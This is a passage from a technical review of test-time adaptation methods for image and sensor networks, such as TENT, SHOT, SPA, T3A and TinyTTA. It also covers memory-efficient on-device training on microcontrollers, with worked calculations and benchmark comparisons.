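Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, added a training step. Their method, TENT, re-estimates the statistics and also adjusts γ and β, but no other weights. Training needs a loss, and without labels the usual one is unavailable. TENT instead minimises the entropy of the network's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty:

H(p) = −Σ p_c log p_c

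Here p_c is the predicted probability of class c, and the sum runs over all classes. Take a camera that knows three species:

| | Zebra | Wildebeest | Impala | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Prediction B | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |

With three classes, entropy ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 1.10 for an even split, so the objective gives a better score to prediction A, which is more confident. The score doesn't depend on the true label. If picture A shows a wildebeest and picture B shows a zebra, prediction A is wrong and still scores better than prediction B, which is correct but less confident.

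One TENT update works like this:

1. A batch of pictures passes through the network, and each normalisation layer computes its mean and variance from that batch.
2. The network outputs its predictions, and the device uses them.
3. Backpropagation computes how the average entropy of the batch would change with each γ and β.
4. Each γ and β moves a small step in the direction that lowers entropy: γ ← γ − α · ∂H/∂γ, and likewise for β, where α is the step size. The next batch uses the new values.

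The gradient of the entropy H with respect to each class's score s_k is −p_k (log p_k + H). For prediction B, this is −0.17 for zebra, 0.05 for wildebeest and 0.12 for impala, so lowering entropy means raising the zebra score and lowering the other two. A step of size 1 taken directly on the scores would change the probabilities to 0.56 for zebra, 0.27 for wildebeest and 0.17 for impala. This makes the prediction better if the animal is a zebra but worse if it is a wildebeest.

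TENT can't adjust one image's scores in isolation, because all images share the same γ and β. If most confident predictions are right, changes that suit the whole batch should also correct some of the doubtful ones. Wang and colleagues found that predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often on CIFAR-100-C, the corrupted version of a 100-class image dataset.

On the most severe corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, TENT cut the error rate of a 26-layer network from 40.8% to 14.3%. Re-estimating the normalization statistics alone cut it to 17.3%, almost 90% of the improvement. But TENT raised the error rate of a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers from 71.3% to 79.8%. This is unsurprising, since TENT reinforces the network's predictions and most of them were wrong. TENT also brought no improvement on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets that researchers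 made by repeating the original collection procedures. The images in both are uncorrupted, but error is still higher than on the original test sets.

### Pseudo-labels from clusters

A pseudo-label is a model's own prediction used as if it were the correct label. The obvious choice is the most probable class, but training on it can reinforce a mistake. In an example from *Do We Really Need to Access the Source Data?* (Liang, Hu and Feng, 2020), a network gives five classes the probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 for a picture that belongs to the second class. Training then pushes the network towards complete certainty in the first class, which is wrong.

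Their method, SHOT, also uses how the target pictures cluster. It computes a centroid for each class by averaging the features of all the target pictures, weighting each picture by its predicted probability of belonging to that class. It then gives each picture the label of the nearest centroid, recomputes the centroids from those labels, and assigns the labels once more. An ambiguous picture whose features resemble those of the wildebeest can then get the label "wildebeest" even if the classifier gave zebra a slightly higher probability.

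SHOT freezes the final classifier and retrains the layers before it. Its loss has a pseudo-label term, an entropy term like TENT's, and a diversity term that is lowest when the average prediction is spread evenly over the classes. The diversity term guards against collapse, in which an adapting model gives nearly the same answer to every input. The entropy term does not prevent collapse, because a collapsed model can have zero entropy.

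Liang and colleagues measured what each term contributes on Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 everyday objects in four styles. The unadapted ResNet-50 averaged 60.2% accuracy. Minimising entropy alone lowered this to 55.5%, adding the diversity term raised it to 70.5%, and adding the cluster-based pseudo-labels raised it to 71.8%. On VisDA-C, where a ResNet-101 trained on computer-generated objects must recognise real ones, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 82.9%.

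These results come from training on the whole target dataset for up to 15 passes. A device would have to store all those images first, and it would get no benefit until training finished.

### Comparing a picture with a damaged copy

Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling only make sense when a network predicts classes. A network that estimates the distance to a car outputs a single number, which has no entropy to minimise. *Self-Bootstrapping for Versatile Test-Time Adaptation* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPA, a method which works for numbers as well as classes. It trains the network to predict for a damaged copy of each picture what it predicts for the original.

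The damage has to remove information without moving anything, because cropping or resizing would change where the car appears to be. SPA therefore randomly removes part of the picture's coarse pattern of light and dark, and adds noise to disturb the fine detail. The prediction for the original is a fixed target, and training adjusts the normalisation layers, plus a small extra layer for classification, to bring the copy's prediction closer to it. In classification, SPA skips a picture when the network is less confident about the original than about the copy.

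These details strongly affect accuracy. On ImageNet-C, the full method scored 70.1%. Accuracy fell to 4.9% when Niu and colleagues let both predictions move towards each other, probably because the easiest way to make two predictions agree is to give the same answer for every image. Accuracy was 25.4% when they used ordinary blur as the damage.

SPA also improved a network that finds cars in three dimensions from a single camera. In simulated fog, SPA raised the network's average precision, a score out of 100, from 7.8 to 34.4, while updating only the normalisation statistics raised it to 23.3.

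### Adjusting only the final classifier

The final layer of a classifier holds one list of weights per class, which acts as a template. The class whose template best matches the image's features gets the highest score. Iwasawa and Matsuo's *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* presents T3A, a method that replaces these templates without changing the rest of the network.

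T3A keeps a collection of feature lists for each class, starting with the original template. When a picture arrives, T3A adds the picture's features to the collection for the class that the original classifier predicts. It then keeps only the least uncertain members of each collection, averages them to make a new template, and classifies the picture with the new templates. The method doesn't need backpropagation. With ten species, 20 examples of each and 128 one-byte features per example, the collections would take about 26 kB.

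T3A raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy across four datasets from 68.6% to 70.1%, and it improved all nine of the other networks that Iwasawa and Matsuo tested. It helps much less with corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, *ZOTTA* (2026), another method without backpropagation, scored 44.9% with a ResNet-50, 14 points more than T3A. Corruption distorts features from the first layers onwards, and new templates can't recover information lost in those layers. Li and colleagues drew the same conclusion in 2016 after finding that domain shift affected the statistics of both shallow and deep layers.

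### The same methods on camera traps

Iwasawa and Matsuo also ran all of these methods except SPA on the same ResNet-50, with each method adapting as the pictures arrived. One dataset, PACS, mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Another, TerraIncognita, contains camera-trap pictures, and the test used locations missing from the training data.

| Method | PACS | Camera traps |
|---|---|---|
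| No adaptation | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| New normalisation statistics | 85.8% | 42.3% |
| TENT | 87.0% | 42.6% |
| SHOT | 84.8% | 34.6% |
| T3A | 85.1% | 44.6% |

All four methods helped on PACS but scored lower than the unadapted model on the camera traps. The unadapted score there had a standard error of 1.8 points, so T3A's drop could be chance, but SHOT's is too large for that. A variant that trained only the final classifier on confident pseudo-labels reached 47.0%, and its difference from the unadapted score could also be chance.

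The mix of animals is the most likely cause, although the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. If nine out of ten pictures at a site show impala, SHOT's diversity term penalises the correct answers. The normalisation statistics have a similar weakness.

### Why the batch matters

Suppose a feature responds to stripes, with a value of about 3 for zebras and 1 for everything else, and half of the training pictures show zebras. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 1, so zebras normalise to +1 and other animals to −1. If a herd then fills a whole batch with zebras, the re-estimated mean is 3, every zebra normalises to roughly 0, and the later layers can no longer use the feature to detect stripes. The method has corrected a label shift as if it were a covariate shift. A bigger batch doesn't help if the extra pictures also show zebras. A batch that is half foggy and half clear causes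 a different problem, because its mean lies between the two conditions and suits neither.

Small batches are a problem even when the mix of classes is right, because the estimates of the mean and variance are noisy. If the batch is a single picture and a feature has one value per picture, the mean equals that value, so x − μ is always 0 and the layer outputs β regardless of the picture. Convolutional layers are less affected because each feature has a value at every position in the picture, and the layer can average over those. But with a single picture, they still lose information about whether the feature is stronger in this picture than in others.

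Rehan and colleagues measured one part of this error. When a device averages the variance within each batch, it misses the variance between batches. With batches of 64 noisy pictures, the missing variance was about 0.1% of the total. With single pictures it was about 8%, rising to 10% in fog and 16% at low contrast. They instead used a running average that gives a batch of B pictures a weight of B/640, so a single picture barely changes the estimate. This kept working with single pictures, whereas a fixed weight failed. However, the estimate adapts slowly. A camera that takes 20 pictures a day needs about a month to collect 640, and the weather may have changed by then.

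Real devices often meet these conditions. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), lists small batches, mixed conditions and a changing balance of classes among the practical difficulties. It also notes that consecutive frames from a car mostly show the same kinds of object. Standard benchmarks avoid much of this by shuffling the pictures.

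Vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, usually normalise each input separately, so they don't depend on batch statistics. Adapting them can still fail. When Niu and colleagues ran TENT on ViT-Base, a vision transformer, its accuracy in fog fell from 65.7% to 2.3%. T3A computes no batch statistics either, but *Test-Time Adaptation of Quantized ViTs via Single-Pass Quantizer-Aligned Recalibration* (2026) reports that T3A's benefit depended on the order of the pictures. On a vision transformer compressed to 6 bits, T3A scored 48.7% on shuffled ImageNet-C pictures and 47.2% when they arrived almost sorted by class, against 47.6% with no adaptation. QuAR, the paper's own method, scored between 54.5% and 54.8% in both cases.

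In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested adaptation on one image at a time, using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. TENT averaged 24.1% accuracy, and 1.5% in fog. SAR, which adds a search for flat regions of the loss landscape, averaged 35.9%. OriTTA, the method the paper introduces, averaged 49.6%. Before deployment, OriTTA uses the frozen classifier to work out where each class's features should lie. It then adapts the network to move the features of reliable-looking images towards those points, which requires no batch statistics.

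OriTTA also stores one picture per class and restores the original weights if the network starts assigning many of the stored pictures to a few classes. For ten species, greyscale pictures of 96 by 96 pixels would take 92 kB, which would fit on some microcontrollers. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, colour pictures at the usual 224 by 224 pixels would take about 150 MB.

### How much the newest methods gain

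The largest recent gains come from vision transformers. The table includes *IMSE* (2026), a newer fine-tuning method. ImageNet-R contains paintings and other renditions, and ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

| Method | Model | Dataset | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA | ViT-Base | ImageNet-C | 55.5% | 70.1% | 14.6 |
| QuAR | 6-bit vision transformer | ImageNet-C | 47.6% | 54.6% | 7.0 |
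| SPA | ViT-Base | ImageNet-R | 59.5% | 68.2% | 8.7 |
| IMSE | ViT-Base | ImageNet-R | 57.2% | 69.8% | 12.6 |
| SPA | ViT-Base | ImageNet-A | 50.5% | 55.4% | 4.9 |
| IMSE | ViT-Base | ImageNet-A | 31.1% | 54.8% | 23.7 |

Combining SPA with TENT and with ActMAD, which matches feature statistics to ones saved from the source data, raised its ImageNet-C score to 71.6%.

Accuracy gains are a poor guide to which method is better. On ImageNet-A, IMSE gained almost five times as much as SPA, but they finished within a point of each other because the two papers started with versions of ViT-Base that had very different accuracy. TENT's gain on ImageNet-A also differed between papers, at 13.4 points in the *IMSE* experiments and 2.3 in Niu and colleagues'. Without any adaptation, the better starting model was only about four points less accurate than the worse one after its best adaptation. Someone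 building a device might therefore do well to look for better starting weights before choosing an adaptation method.

It is also unclear how much of this carries over to small devices. ViT-Base is far too large for a microcontroller's RAM, and SPA and TENT need more memory for backpropagation.

### When the normalisation layers are gone

On a microcontroller, the network often has no normalisation layers left to adapt. A batch normalisation layer normally sits between a convolution and the activation function that follows it, as *An Overview of Arithmetic Adaptations for Inference of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) describes. After training, its four numbers per feature are constants, so the layer only multiplies and adds. Engineers therefore merge it into the convolution, whose weights W and constant b′ become

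W′ = W · γ / √(σ² + ε)

b′ = β − μ · γ / √(σ² + ε)

The merged network gives the same answers with one fewer layer. Microcontrollers usually run networks using integer arithmetic, and Rehan and colleagues call merging mandatory for doing this efficiently.

For the feature with mean 2, standard deviation 1, γ = 1 and β = 0, the merged constant b′ is −2. A feature with mean 3 and β = 1, and the other values unchanged, would have the same constant. The device can't recover the mean from −2, so it has no statistic to replace, and TENT has no separate γ and β to train. On an 8-bit ResNet-20, Rehan and colleagues found that re-estimating the statistics gained 20.1 points on CIFAR-10-C before merging and nothing afterwards, although the corruptions did just as much damage to the merged network.

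T3A starts from the final classifier's weights, which merging leaves intact, and builds its store of features from the pictures that arrive. Rehan and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they also rule out T3A on the grounds that the device would hold no such store.

A device can still re-estimate statistics after batch normalization is merged into a convolution if the developer records β and |γ| for each feature before merging. These are the mean and standard deviation of the merged convolution's output on the source data, so the device can later measure how far its outputs have drifted and rescale them to match.

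## How can a network be trained within a device's memory?

TENT, SHOT and SPA use backpropagation, as does ordinary training with labels. Because backpropagation stores activations that inference can discard, a method that trains very few weights can still need too much memory.

### Counting the memory

A 3×3 convolution with 16 input and 16 output channels has 3 × 3 × 16 × 16 = 2,304 weights, but when applied to a 32×32 map it produces 16 × 32 × 32 = 16,384 output values. At 8 bits per number, the weights take about 2 kB and the output about 16 kB. At 32 bits, which training normally uses, they take about 9 kB and 64 kB.

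During inference, the device needs only one layer's input and output at a time. Ten such layers in a row therefore need about 32 kB of RAM for activations at 8 bits, and an eleventh would not change this. In training, the depth matters. Each layer computes y = Wx + b. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, backpropagation computes

gradient for W = g · xᵀ

gradient for b = g

gradient for x = Wᵀ · g

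and passes the gradient for x back to the previous layer. The formula for W contains x, the layer's input. The device doesn't know g until the forward pass has reached the loss and the backward pass has returned to this layer, so it has to keep x all that time. Ten layers mean ten stored maps, and each extra image in a batch adds ten more.

| Ten layers of this size | Weights | Activations in RAM |
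|---|---|---|
| Inference, 8 bits | 23 kB | 32 kB |
| Training on one image, 8 bits | 23 kB | 160 kB |
| Training on one image, 32 bits | 92 kB | 640 kB |
| Training on a batch of eight, 32 bits | 92 kB | 5.1 MB |

Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FoCTTA*, write the same estimate as a formula:

memory ≈ Σ [m(θ_l) + B · m(a_l)]

Here m(θ_l) is the memory for the weights of layer l, m(a_l) is the memory for its activations on one input, B is the batch size, and the sum runs over the layers.

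The formula leaves out some of the memory and computation that training needs. In the example, the weight gradients take another 92 kB, and Adam, a popular training algorithm, stores two more numbers per weight. Deutel, Hannig and colleagues (2024), in *On-Device Training of Fully Quantized Deep Neural Networks on Cortex-M Microcontrollers*, point out that weights that change during use have to move from flash to RAM. They also estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

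The share of training memory used by activations depends on the network and the batch size. Akbulut, Geier and Schlichtmann (2027) estimate in *MemFLoRA* that fully training MobileNetV2 on motion-sensor data in batches of 64 takes 667 MB, of which 640 MB is stored activations. For T-ResNet, another convolutional network, with a batch size of one, the total is 9 MB and only a tenth of that is activations.

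### Why training only the normalisation layers saves little

Suppose a batch normalisation layer follows each of the ten convolutions, and the device trains only the scales γ and offsets β, as TENT does. There are then 32 trainable numbers per layer instead of 2,336. But the gradient for γ is the sum of g times the normalised input over all positions in the map, so the device has to store that input, which is another 16,384 values.

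Training all the weights requires storing two activation maps per layer, one for the convolution and one for the normalisation. Training only γ and β removes the need for the convolution's map, because the gradient for its input x depends on the weights W but not on x. This cuts the trainable parameters by nearly 99% but the stored activations by only about half. Measurements by Jia, Kwon and colleagues in *TinyTTA* fit this estimate. On an EfficientNet, TENT needed 24.0 MB when it trained all the weights and 13.0 MB when it trained only the normalisation layers. Both versions took 0.51 seconds per image on a Raspberry Pi Zero 2W.

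TENT also needs large batches, which multiply its memory use further. In one test by Hu and colleagues, TENT outperformed the unadapted network only when it used about eight times as much memory as that network, which used 36.5 MB.

Training only the constants b takes much less memory, since their gradient is g itself. The device still has to store which values the activation function set to zero, but that takes only one bit per value, or 2 kB per layer.

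### Training selected layers in 8 bits

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory*, trained convolutional networks on an STM32F746, a microcontroller with 320 kB of RAM and 1 MB of flash. Many later systems build on their approach or are compared with it. They had to solve two problems, one with the arithmetic and one with the choice of layers to update.

Quantisation can make weight updates too small to take effect. An 8-bit layer stores each weight as an integer and keeps a scale s, so that the real weight is s times the integer. If s is 0.01, a weight of 0.50 is stored as 50. With a gradient of 0.2 and a step size of 0.1, the weight should fall by 0.02, so the integer should fall by 2. But raising the integer by one raises the weight by only 0.01, so the gradient with respect to the integer is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. An ordinary update would subtract 0.0002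 from 50, and rounding would return the result to 50. Lin and colleagues multiply the integer's gradient by 1/s², here 10,000, which restores the step of 2.

Across eight image datasets, 8-bit training averaged 64.9% accuracy without this rescaling and 73.5% with it, compared with 73.3% for 32-bit training. Using Adam instead of rescaling raised the 8-bit average to 71.8% but tripled the memory needed.

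To choose the layers, Lin and colleagues first measured on a server how much accuracy improved when they trained each layer, or a fraction of its channels. A search program then looked for the combination that fitted the memory limit and had the largest total improvement. For MCUNet, an image network designed for microcontrollers, with a limit of 100 kB of extra memory, the search selected the constants of the last 22 layers and some or all of the weights in six layers. Training the middle of the network takes the least memory, because early layers have large maps and late layers have many weights.

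Selective training, combined with an order of computation that needs less memory, cut peak memory by a factor of 20 to 21. On the task of detecting whether a picture contains a person, on-device training used 206 kB and reached 89.1% accuracy, compared with 88.7% for the same network trained on a server.

Deutel and colleagues object that this method fixes the choice of layers before deployment, when nobody knows what the new data will look like. Their system decides for each training example which gradients are large enough to be worth computing. This made training up to 8.7 times as fast as updating every weight.

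Deutel and colleagues also handle the 8-bit weights differently, letting their range grow or shrink as training changes them. The device converts a layer's weights to floating-point numbers and subtracts the update. It then finds the new smallest and largest values, sets the scale to their difference divided by 255, and stores the weights as 8-bit integers again. To get the benefit of a batch without storing one, the device processes one example at a time and adds up the gradients before updating the weights. In the ten-layer example, the buffer for these gradients takes 92 kB whatever the batch size, whereas processing the images together would take another 640 kB for each image. Deutel and colleagues report using 34.8% less memory than related work, on chips as small as the Cortex-M0+.

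It is unclear which layers a device should train when it has no labels. Hu and colleagues simulate shifts before deployment by altering the training images, and record the size of each layer's gradient. The device then trains only the layers with the largest gradients, using entropy minimisation. In their tests, this method favoured early layers, while choosing layers by the size of their weights gave worse results than no adaptation. Lin and colleagues found that later layers mattered more. Both results may be right, because the two groups studied different shifts. Hu and colleagues adapted to image corruption, which distorts features from the first layer onwards. Lin and colleagues adapted to new sets of categories, for which the early edge detectors were probably still good enough. If so, correcting for corruption from weather and lenses takes more memory than adapting to new categories,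 since the early layers have the largest activation maps.

Hu and colleagues report using a third as much memory as earlier methods, averaged across batch sizes, while improving accuracy by 8.1% on CIFAR-10-C but only 0.2% on ImageNet-C.

### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, was designed for large language models. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

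W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has M rows and N columns, then B is M by r and A is r by N, where the rank r is small. For a 256 by 256 matrix with r = 2, the device trains 1,024 numbers instead of 65,536. After training, it can add BA to W₀ and discard B and A, so inference needs no more computation or memory than before.

A convolution's weights form a four-dimensional block (output channels, input channels, height and width), which does not fit this scheme directly. *LoRA-Edge* (Kwak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) therefore factorises the block into a chain of four small pieces whose product approximates the original weights. It sets the output-channel piece to zero, so that the chain adds nothing at first, and trains only that piece. For the convolution with 16 output channels, a rank of 2 leaves 32 numbers to train instead of 2,304.

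Kwak and colleagues tested the method on activity recognition, in which a network uses body-worn sensors to detect whether someone is walking, cycling or opening a door. They adapted three networks to new people, new sensor positions or badly placed sensors. The method trained at most 1.49% of the parameters and always scored within 4.7 points of full training. On a Jetson Orin Nano, it reached 85% of full training's score in under a second on average.

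Akbulut and colleagues argue that low-rank methods like this one economise on the wrong thing. Their method, MemFLoRA, starts from the rule that no training step may need a layer's full-width input. It applies this rule to each part of the network:

- A frozen random matrix P first reduces the layer's input to r channels, and the device trains only the matrix U that expands the result again. The gradient for U depends on the r channels alone.
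- The batch normalisation layers use fixed statistics. They then only multiply and add constants, and their backward pass needs no stored activations.
- For each value that passes through the activation function, the device stores one bit.

For the 32×32 map, the reduced input at rank 2 has 2,048 values of 4 bytes each, which take 8 kB, and the bits take another 2 kB. An ordinary convolution and its normalisation layer would store 128 kB.

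Akbulut and colleagues measured the effect on a Jetson Orin Nano, using T-ResNet, a rank of 2 and batches of 64:

| Method | Trainable parameters | Stored for the backward pass | Total GPU memory requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 560,900 | 47.8 MB | 66.2 MB |
| LoRA-Edge | 2,300 | 32.8 MB | 44.8 MB |
| MemFLoRA | 10,600 | 0.8 MB | 19.4 MB |

LoRA-Edge trained 0.4% of the parameters but requested 68% of the memory. MemFLoRA trained more than four times as many parameters and requested less than half as much memory.

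The last column matters most to someone choosing a chip. Akbulut and colleagues' headline saving of 94.9% to 97.3% leaves out inputs and temporary buffers. With these included, the saving for T-ResNet is 71%. For MobileNetV2, total memory fell from 673 MB to 95 MB, most of it used by temporary buffers in the first few layers. These figures are for large batches, but even with one example at a time, T-ResNet needs an estimated 2.4 MB for training, more than most microcontrollers have. Akbulut and colleagues did not test the method on a microcontroller, and they report no power or energy figures.

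MemFLoRA achieved most of the improvement that full training did. Over three datasets and two networks, the macro F1 score averaged 57.9 out of 100 without adaptation and 87.8 after full training. MemFLoRA averaged 82.7 across three ranks, ahead of LoRA-Edge at 77.7. A variant that repeats the forward pass so that it can train P as well averaged 83.9, but needed slightly more computation than full training. The frozen network's normalisation layer rescales its output, and the new branch needs the same rescaling. Without it, the score on one dataset fell from 76 to 20.

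But the comparison with LoRA-Edge is probably unfair. Kwak and colleagues trained LoRA-Edge with a step size of 0.01, while Akbulut and colleagues used 0.001 for every method. All the runs stopped after 50 steps, so a method with too small a step size would stop well short of its best score. For T-ResNet with displaced sensors, Kwak and colleagues report a score of 94.8 for LoRA-Edge, while Akbulut and colleagues report 63.1 at the same rank. The two teams also prepared the data differently, so step size may not explain the whole gap. Step size doesn't affect the memory comparison.

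A device can compress a transformer's activations during training. *Efficient Resource-Constrained Training of Transformers via Subspace Optimization* (Nguyen, Tartaglione and Nguyen, 2025) presents WASI, which factorises both weights and activations. Suppose a layer receives 8 images, each with 64 patches and 128 features per patch, or 65,536 values in all. If the values follow regular enough patterns, the device can approximate them with a core of 4 × 8 × 16 numbers and three thin matrices, for a total of 3,104 numbers.

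Finding the best factors at every training step would take too much computation. Fine-tuning changes a network only slightly at each step, so the factors from the previous step are nearly right, and WASI can correct them with little computation. Unlike LoRA, it also keeps the weights factorised after training, which speeds up inference.

Nguyen and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training on the Swin Transformer, an image network, with up to 62 times less memory. That figure covers only some of the network's linear layers, so the saving for a whole device would be smaller. On a Raspberry Pi 5, their method trained a vision transformer about 1.4 times as fast as ordinary training.

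### Planning memory before deployment

Ordinary training software assigns a memory address to each value while the program runs. A compiler for a small chip can assign addresses in advance, because it can work out from the full sequence of forward and backward steps when the device will first and last need each value. Values that the device never needs at the same time can share an address. The compiler can also reorder the steps. If the device updates a layer's weights as soon as it has their gradient, it can discard that gradient before computing the next one.

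In *TrainDeeploy*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a compiler of this kind and used it to train a transformer with 280,000 parameters on a simulated low-power chip. With 128 kB of fast memory and about 2.5 MB of external memory, the chip performed up to 11 updates per second. LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 15 but lowered peak memory for activations and gradients by only 19% to 23%. With a matrix accelerator switched on, LoRA was sometimes slower than fully training the same layers, because its many small multiplications left much of the accelerator idle.

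BioTrain, from the same group, trains whole convolutional networks on a real chip, the GAP9. This chip has 128 kB of fast memory beside its processor cores and 1.5 MB of slower on-chip memory. BioTrain's compiler cuts each recording into short stretches that fit in the fast memory. The gradient for a convolution's weights is a sum over all moments in the recording, so the chip can compute it one stretch at a time and add up the results. While the cores work on one stretch, a separate circuit fetches the next.

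Training even a tiny network can take a lot of memory when its inputs are long. For brain signals (EEG), Wang and colleagues used a network with 7,900 parameters, which take about 32 kB. Each 3.8-second trial has 8 channels with 1,900 readings per channel, and training on eight trials together would need 5.36 MB. BioTrain instead processes one trial at a time and adds up the gradients over eight trials. Batch normalisation needs statistics from all eight trials at once, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single trial. Peak memory fell to 0.67 MB, an eighth of the original figure.

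The table shows the results for new wearers with EEG and electrical signals from eye movements (EOG). The energy values are for one update on eight trials.

| Training | EEG accuracy | EEG memory | EEG energy | EOG accuracy | EOG memory | EOG energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | – | – | 78.1% | – | – |
| Last layer only | 74.8% | 0.19 MB | 16.1 mJ | 83.3% | 0.11 MB | 1.8 mJ |
| All layers, batch normalisation | 80.0% | 5.36 MB (too large) | – | 88.7% | 2.24 MB (too large) | – |
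| All layers, group normalisation | 86.4% | 0.67 MB | 20.2 mJ | 87.7% | 0.28 MB | 4.5 mJ |

Training every layer was clearly worthwhile for EEG, where it gained 11.6 points over training only the last layer and used about a quarter more energy. For EOG, it gained 4.4 points and used two and a half times as much energy. The difference between the two kinds of normalisation could easily be due to chance, because results varied a lot among the few participants.

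Power stayed below 50 mW. A training session with 40 passes over 200 trials takes about 8 minutes for EEG and 1.5 minutes for EOG. The EEG session uses about 20 joules, so a 320 mAh battery could run 211 such sessions if it powered nothing else. The 0.67 MB excludes the stored trials. At two bytes per reading, 200 EEG trials take about 6 MB, which is four times the capacity of the GAP9's slower on-chip memory. A product would therefore need external memory to store them.

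### TinyTTA

BioTrain fits backpropagation through the whole network within a device's memory. TinyTTA (Jia et al.) avoids most of that backpropagation and needs no labels. It divides a trained network into a few consecutive submodules, grouping layers whose activations take similar amounts of memory. In ResNet-50, for example, the groups are layers 1–15, 16–28, 29–44 and 45–52. Each submodule gets an exit, a small classifier that makes a prediction from that submodule's output.

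Before deployment, the developer trains the submodules and exits on labelled source data, and also trains the submodules to imitate the features of the original network. On the device, adaptation works as follows:

1. A picture passes through the first submodule, and the first exit makes a prediction.
2. If the entropy of the prediction is below a threshold, the device accepts the answer and skips the remaining submodules.
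3. Otherwise, the picture continues to the next submodule and its exit.
4. The device adjusts the exits that the picture has reached, using entropy minimisation, and leaves the submodules unchanged.

Gradients never enter the submodules, so the device doesn't need to store their activations. The network might classify a clear picture of a zebra at the first exit but run all its layers on one taken in fog.

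The exits can't use batch normalisation, because a microcontroller adapts to one picture at a time. They use weight standardisation, which rescales the weights instead of the activations:

W̃ = (W − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the layer's weights. Weights of 1, 2 and 3 become roughly −1.2, 0 and 1.2 whatever images the camera takes, so neither the batch size nor the mix of animals affects the calculation.

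On the Raspberry Pi Zero 2W, which has 512 MB of RAM, TinyTTA raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average across four networks and four datasets. It took 0.22 seconds and 0.44 joules per image, less than half of what TENT used. With an EfficientNet it needed 5.65 MB, compared with TENT's 13.0 MB. Jia and colleagues also ran MCUNet on an STM32H747 microcontroller with a 512 kB memory limit, using images from CIFAR-10-C:

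| | Accuracy | RAM | Flash | Time per image | Energy per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network, no adaptation | 60.2% | 82.8 kB | 290 kB | 55.8 ms | 12.7 mJ |
| TinyTTA | 64.3% | 123 kB | 375 kB | 50.7 ms | 11.5 mJ |

TinyTTA is faster than plain inference here because many images leave the network at an early exit. The adaptation itself saves no time, so the same network with its exits frozen would presumably be faster still. The 4.1-point gain in accuracy may also come partly from the exits and the extra training that came with them, since the original network had neither.

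Jia and colleagues highlight an improvement of up to 57.6%, but this compares TinyTTA with methods whose accuracy had collapsed. With one image per batch, TinyTTA scored 63.6% on one dataset and the second-best method scored 6.3%, far below the network's score without adaptation. TinyTTA's gain of about four points over no adaptation is a better guide to what a device owner would get. Jia and colleagues tested only images and one type of microcontroller. A developer also has to retrain the network to add the exits.

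### Where the labels come from

TinyTTA and FoCTTA adapt without labels. The other methods in this section mostly assume that somebody or something supplies the right answers after deployment.

Labels usually come from a calibration session, in which the device or a technician prompts the user to perform specific actions. If a headset prompts its wearer to move their tongue for the next few seconds, it can label that recording "tongue". Wang and colleagues assume one such session on the first day and another whenever the signals have drifted. In their long-term test, the network trained on the first 80% of each new session and then classified the rest. BioTrain's results over successive sessions therefore apply to a wearer who recalibrates the device every time, which is a considerable burden on the user of a consumer product.

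Activity recognition requires even more of the user. Kwak and colleagues and Akbulut and colleagues both made 80% of the new wearer's data available for training, with labels. Fifty training steps with batches of 64 use 3,200 labelled examples, counting repeats, and one of the datasets has 33 activities. The scores may also be somewhat optimistic. In Akbulut and colleagues' data, consecutive examples share half of their readings, so a random split would put overlapping examples in the training and test sets.

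With few labels, training more of the network can reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues adapted TrainDeeploy's transformer from images of everyday objects to satellite images, using 50 labelled examples per class. Accuracy was 76.7% when they trained only the final classifier, 81.5% when they trained the last two transformer blocks, and 80.5% when they used LoRA on those two blocks. Training the entire network, which takes the most memory, gave only 64.9%, probably because it overfitted the few examples.

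A second sensor can replace human labels, as it did when Cereda and colleagues adapted a pose estimation network on a nano-drone. In general, the network makes a prediction from its camera while another sensor measures the same quantity or a geometrically related one. The loss is the difference between the prediction and the measurement. The extra sensor is needed only during adaptation, so it can be one that is too heavy, expensive or power-hungry for constant use.

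The network also learns the second sensor's errors, so if that sensor reads 10 cm too far, the network will too. The two measurements have to match in time as well, because at 1 metre per second, a delay of a tenth of a second adds another 10 cm of error.

This approach works much better for estimating distances and positions than for identifying species. A wildlife camera has no cheap second sensor that can tell a wildebeest from an impala. It could learn from rangers' reports of false tiger alerts, but those reports would not help it detect the tigers it misses, because missed tigers produce no reports.

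## Can a device adapt without backpropagation?

The methods in the previous section reduce the memory backpropagation needs, but many deployed networks can't run backpropagation at all, however much memory the device has.

Software is one obstacle, because an inference engine has code to compute each layer's output but usually not gradients. Bohdal, Li and colleagues wrote in *Feed-Forward Latent Domain Adaptation* (2022) that most embedded platforms do not support backpropagation. Purpose-built compilers have since made training possible on a few chips, but in 2026 Pavan and colleagues still found inference-only tools for neural accelerators.

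Integer arithmetic is another obstacle. If a layer rounds its outputs to steps of 0.01, then 0.502 and 0.503 both become 0.50. A slight change therefore usually has no effect on the loss, and the slope is zero. Backpropagation multiplies slopes together, so these zeros make the gradients of all the earlier layers zero too. Lin and colleagues trained 8-bit networks, as did Deutel and colleagues, but both groups wrote special software to do it. In *LeanTTA*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2025) consider such training infeasible on most devices without special software.

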